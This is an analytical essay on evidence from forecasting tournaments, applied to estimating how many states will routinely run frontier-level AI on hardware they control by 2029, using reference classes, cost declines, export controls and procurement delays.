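The largest test of ways to improve political forecasts was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of precisely worded questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won the tournament.

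The project randomly assigned some people to receive training, so it could measure the effect. The training took under an hour and taught people, among other things, to look for comparable past cases and average several estimates. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in the four years of the tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams also helped.

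Selection made a bigger difference. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Most would have fallen back to average if their success had been luck. Tetlock and Gardner also write that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

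The project combined its forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the average further from 50%. Moving the average makes sense because each person holds only part of the evidence. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event 70% likely, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more than 70% confident. In the first year, the combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60%. That group's score already came from averaging many people's forecasts, so better weighting and better forecasters improved on averaging alone.

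Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, though, while forecasts of spread often look five or ten years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. The nuclear specialists who ranked candidate states well over 25 years are an exception, but only a few states in that study changed status. Long-range forecasters also get little practice, since they may wait a decade to learn whether they were right.

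Good forecasters can also be wrong in the same way, as superforecasters were about AI progress in the 2022 tournament. One remedy is to break a ten-year question into shorter ones, such as how many states will sign a contract this year and how many will be using the system a year later. This should give faster feedback, but nobody has shown that people who forecast well on the short questions also forecast the ten-year total well.

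### Which method reduces which error

No method in these tests covers the whole problem, so a forecaster will usually need several. The table matches the methods to the errors in the historical record. "Tested" means researchers have compared the method's forecasts with outcomes, and "inferred" means the match is a judgement based on the cases and theory.

| Method | Error it should reduce | Tested or inferred | Main weakness |
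|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Assuming that every able state will adopt, as with the bomb in the 1960s | Inferred from the nuclear case | Fails when the pace changes, and gives nothing before the first followers appear |
| S-curve | Extending a slow start in a straight line, as with armed drones | Tested on products and energy technologies; inferred for counts of states | Unreliable before the midpoint |
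| Correction for low fitted ceilings | Expecting growth to stop too soon | Tested in simulations; inferred for counts of states | Needs a reasonable number of observations |
| Several ceilings, each with a probability | Relying on one wrong ceiling | Inferred | Someone must still choose the ceilings |
| Wright's law | Treating the first version's price as permanent, as with computers | Tested for costs; inferred for numbers of adopters | Needs a forecast of output, and fails if costs rise |
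| Structured comparison with past cases | Mirror-imaging, as with the Soviet bomb | Tested on conflicts and projects; inferred for spread among states | A poor choice of cases can decide the answer |
| Averaging forecasters | One person's extreme view, such as Groves's | Tested on political questions, mostly within a year; inferred for longer periods | Leaves shared errors in place |
| Training and selecting forecasters | Ignoring past cases and giving careless probabilities | Tested on political questions, mostly within a year; inferred for longer periods | Slow feedback on long forecasts |

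## Applying the methods: how many states will run advanced AI

How many states will, by the end of 2029, routinely use a model as capable as the best of late 2026 on hardware they control? A forecaster can estimate a range by combining several of the methods above. Some of the numbers needed are sourced, meaning they come from a named work or an earlier count. Others are assumed, and readers with better estimates can replace them.

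### Writing the question

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI tried both models on its own office tasks, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee. So a state can pass this test without having AI that can replace its officials.

A usable criterion would be:

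"On 31 December 2029, how many of the 193 UN member states will have a national government body in which at least 500 staff used a qualifying language model on most working days of the previous six months? A model qualifies if it scores at least as high as Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated by the November 2026 method, and runs on computers that the government could keep running if every foreign supplier stopped cooperating."

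The date of the method matters because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month. The score should be for the copy the state runs, since a ministry may compress a model to fit a smaller machine, which reduces the model's ability. No existing survey would settle the question, so a panel would have to decide from audits, contracts and interviews. It should also publish the number of states it could not classify, many of which will be unclassified because of their armies.

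An easier variant of the question is how many states have a ministry that has paid for access to such a model, no matter who owns the computers it runs on. A harder variant is how many states have a company or public body that has trained such a model from scratch.

### Reference classes that disagree

The table shows how many states had each earlier technology after about three years. All the counts are sourced, but it is an assumption that the spread of any of these technologies resembles that of advanced AI.

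| Reference class | Period | States |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Three years from the first test in 1945 | 1 |
| Armed drones, once Turkey was selling widely | End of 2019 to end of 2022 | 16 newcomers |
| Internet | Three years from 1983 | About 19, if a tenth of all states adopted that fast |
| Government-backed AI projects | December 2022 to June 2026 | 69, with the US and China |

The highest answer is 69 times the lowest. The bomb is a poor match for running a model because nobody sold bombs. The AI projects are a poor match for routine use because a government could be counted just for announcing a plan. Drones are a closer match, since a state buys the equipment, trains a crew and can pay the seller for help, but that count records deliveries, not regular flights. The internet figure is based on a country's first users, who were seldom its ministries. The last two classes suggest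 a starting estimate of 10 to 30 states, though their close agreement is partly luck.

Some people object that AI has no good reference class. They argue that no earlier technology could write its own manual or spread as a free download, and that choosing drones rather than AI projects as the comparison largely determines the forecast. They are right that the choice matters, which is a reason to give a wide range. But a forecaster who rejects every reference class still has to give a number, and that number implies a pace. A forecast of 150 states implies about five newcomers a month from mid-2027. Announcing a first AI project is much easier than qualifying, yet fewer than two governments a month did so in the first half of 2026. A forecast of three states implies that only one government outside the United States and China will qualify in three years. Either forecast might be right, but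 forecasters who name no comparison hide their assumptions from people who could check them.

### The lag and the delay of procurement

The best open-weight models have recently been three to nine months behind the leading models overall. Assuming this gap holds, a state could download a model at the required level between February and August 2027.

Procurement takes longer, and the durations here are assumptions. A ministry that already runs a language model on its own computers might need six months to test and approve a better one. A ministry starting from nothing might need a year to get the money into a budget, nine months for a tender, and nine more to install the machines and train staff. If it started in May 2027, it would finish in November 2029, and a three-month slip would make it miss the deadline. With armed drones, the delay ranged from a few months to eight years.

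Governments that wait for the model before ordering the computers will therefore mostly miss the date. Those that had a project under way in 2026 have a large advantage, so the CNAS index is a better guide to which states will qualify than national wealth alone.

### Why estimates of the fall in price differ

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 40% a year to many hundredfold.

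The fast estimates track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed test score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, finds that this cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls by a factor of 75 a year when a score is first reached, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

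An earlier estimate by Epoch AI tracked the price per token instead, and found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a factor of only 5 to 10, and gives three reasons for the difference. It prices the whole test, and newer models that reason at length use many more tokens to answer the same question. Its data begin in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast first year. It also covers nearly ten times as many models per test.

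Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that across the whole market, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the test scores give falls of 29% to 59%. Suppose a firm sells a model for $4 and then brings out a better one, also for $4, while a rival matches the old model for 30 cents. Epoch AI's method would record a fall from $4 to 30 cents. Zhu's method fits a line through all the models on sale, so the 30-cent model is one point among many. In his data, nearly all the decline came from better new models entering at about the old price, and models already on sale hardly got cheaper.

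Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This doesn't refute the fast estimates, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use and had to apply it to earlier months.

### A ministry's yearly bill

Suppose that a ministry has 10,000 officials, and each sends a model 250,000 tokens and receives 50,000 on each of 220 working days a year. These quantities are assumed. The ministry then sends 550 billion tokens a year and receives 110 billion. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak price in September 2026 as $1.32 per million tokens sent and $3.96 per million received, so the bill is

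550,000 × $1.32 + 110,000 × $3.96 ≈ $1.16 million.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is not as good as the best models of late 2026. But Zhu finds that new models launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so we can reasonably assume that an open-weight model at the required level will cost about this much in 2027. At the prices *WorkFactory* (2026) lists for October 2026, the bill would be $0.57 million for GLM-5.3 and $1.76 million for Qwen3.8-Max.

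| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Bill two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye, average | $6,900 |
| 5 to 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues | $12,000 to $46,000 |
| 4.7 times | Roodman and Bye, for a score reached two years before | $53,000 |
| 40% | Zhu | $419,000 |
| None | Assumed | $1.16 million |

The bill is about 60 times as large at the slow rate as at the fast one, but the choice of rate hardly affects the forecast. Even if prices don't fall at all, the ministry pays $116 per official per year, about 1% of the assumed $10,000 annual cost of an official. Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks near the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost. Few governments would turn down AI at these prices, though the rate would matter a great deal to a ministry whose officials used the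 model a hundred times as much.

A ministry with its own machines doesn't pay by the token. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. If the ministry bought a hundred at $40,000 each, it would spend $4 million before servers and staff. After that, it would gain only from newer models that need less computing for the same result, not from cheaper chips or price wars between suppliers. Gundlach and colleagues put that part of the price decline at about threefold a year, so machines that served 10,000 officials in 2027 could serve about 90,000 in 2029.

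### What could stop the spread

**Chip export controls.** The newest American rule dates from 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, newly including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They also need one for any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more computing than a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

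The rule mainly targets China, but it could affect this forecast through Brazil and the other four. Chips sent there for American companies are exempt, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients must report monthly. A Brazilian ministry may therefore find it easier to rent from an American data centre in São Paulo than to import its own machines, and renting satisfies only the easier variant. The effect on other states could be small, because the same rule cancelled the Biden administration's wider system of country tiers, and most applications for the United Arab Emirates now get a presumption of approval. The rule may also change, since the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

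A state that is refused chips could look for another seller, as drone buyers did. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to improve substantially by 2030 but thinks export controls will limit how far Huawei can expand. A shortage would matter less to a ministry that wants a hundred chips than to a company that wants a hundred thousand, provided Huawei has any to spare after supplying China.

**Restricted release.** In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The restriction barely changes the count of states, because the criterion uses a general index. But it matters for armed forces that want a model for attacking networks, because they can't buy that ability from OpenAI and the open-weight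 models tested so far are further behind in it than in most other skills. Military cyber tools need a separate forecast, which would give a lower number of states.

**An end to open-weight releases.** This could reduce the count more than anything else here, since nearly every state outside the United States and China would rely on an open-weight model. Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of becoming less open, but in early December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the frontier. One release at the required level would be enough, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The assumed chance that no such release comes in time to be useful is 20%.

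**Power supply.** Electricity limits training AI far more than using it. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and few states could pay for or power one. Assuming each chip draws two kilowatts including cooling, a ministry running AI on a hundred chips would need 200 kilowatts, a five-thousandth of that data centre's power. Frequent power cuts could still make renting a foreign service more attractive than running its own chips.

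**States choosing not to adopt.** A government that can rent the newest model may see little reason to run an older one itself. Governments could also lose interest if investment collapsed. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that too much investment can produce cycles of boom and bust. The model does not predict when a bust would happen, and a bust might make second-hand chips cheap as well as reduce the number of free models.

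### The late adopter's argument

One remedy for mirror-imaging is to have someone argue the follower state's case. Suppose this person advises the finance minister of a country with 12 million people, no AI laboratory and one modest government data centre.

She would begin by pointing out that her country needs neither a frontier laboratory nor the newest chips. The developers wanted those chips because training takes months even on the fastest machines, but officials drafting letters can tolerate a slower answer. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* notes that the American controls cover only the most advanced chips, so she could buy a larger number of weaker ones without a licence. She would order them before any suitable model existed, because the same machines can run whichever one comes out.

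As her next shortcut, she would wait for a similar country to put a model into its own tax office, then copy its tender documents, security tests and rules on who checks the answers. The first developers had no use for this shortcut, since they had no old tax office to change. She would also pay the supplier's engineers to run the machines for two years, as buyers of Turkish drones have done. That is compatible with the criterion only if her own staff could take over when the engineers left.

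If tax letters are the only job, she might then settle for a small model trained on them, which may do the job well enough, as Apertus does for confidential translation in Ticino. The ministry would control a useful AI, but her country would not be counted because the model would fall short of the required score. Her argument is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for countries with a project already under way, but by less than it first seems.

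### The range

The next table groups the 193 UN member states by how far they had got in June 2026. The number of states with their own model, 20, is an assumption, slightly below the maximum of 25 that CNAS's figures allow. The other group sizes follow from CNAS's total of 67, all of which are treated as UN members. All the chances are also assumed, and apply if a suitable open-weight model appears.

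| Group | States | Chance that each qualifies: low, middle, high | Expected number, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | 100% in all cases | 2 |
| Own model trained from scratch | 20 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 10 |
| Another government-backed project | 47 | 7%, 20%, 40% | 9 |
| No known project | 124 | 1%, 3%, 8% | 4 |

The middle case gives 25 states, the low case 12 and the high case 46. The low case uses the low chance for every group because the same problems, such as slow budgets or a chip shortage, would hold back all of them at once.

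If no suitable open-weight model appears, the number might be between 3 and 15, with a median of 7 (assumed). It would include states with a strong domestic developer and any that persuade a foreign firm to install a closed model on government machines. The overall 80% range is about 7 to 43 states, if there is an 80% chance that a suitable open-weight model appears and the range for each situation covers 80% of its possibilities.

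A fair range for the easier variant is 110 to 170 states. People in more than 150 countries were already using Claude in 2025, and a ministry needs only a contract to get access, though sanctions and poverty will exclude some states. A fair range for the harder variant is 2 to 8 states. South Korea and France have developers that can train large models, but the models they had produced by 2026 were well behind the frontier. Both ranges are assumptions.

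### Observations that should change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers in advance for reconsidering a forecast. This prevents the forecaster from explaining away evidence against it later. All the thresholds in this table are assumptions.

| Observation | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases | One reaches the required score by April 2027 | None has by the end of 2027 |
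| Procurement records | 40 governments have signed contracts for their own AI computers by mid-2028 | Fewer than 15 have |
| Chip shipments | Licences for foreign ministries usually come within three months | Officials refuse them or leave them pending for a year |
| Audited use | Auditors in ten states find daily use by hundreds of staff by the end of 2028 | Auditors mostly find idle machines |

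The first trigger shows how much one observation can matter. Suppose that 2027 ends without a suitable open-weight model. If releases are going to continue, there is perhaps a 10% chance of such a long wait (assumed). If they have ended, the wait is certain. The chance that they have ended then rises from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%,

and the average forecast falls from about 21 states to 12.

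Procurement records are the best early sign, because a tender comes a year or more before regular use and many governments have to publish theirs. These records don't cover armies that buy in secret. National totals of chip shipments are less useful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026, so a ministry's order of a hundred wouldn't be noticeable. Records that name the recipient would help more. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Other governments could require the same.

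Audited use comes last and counts most, because it is the only one of the four that measures whether a state is running advanced AI. An auditor would use the logs to count how many different officials used the model each day, confirm which model was running, and disconnect the foreign supplier for a day to see whether the service continued.
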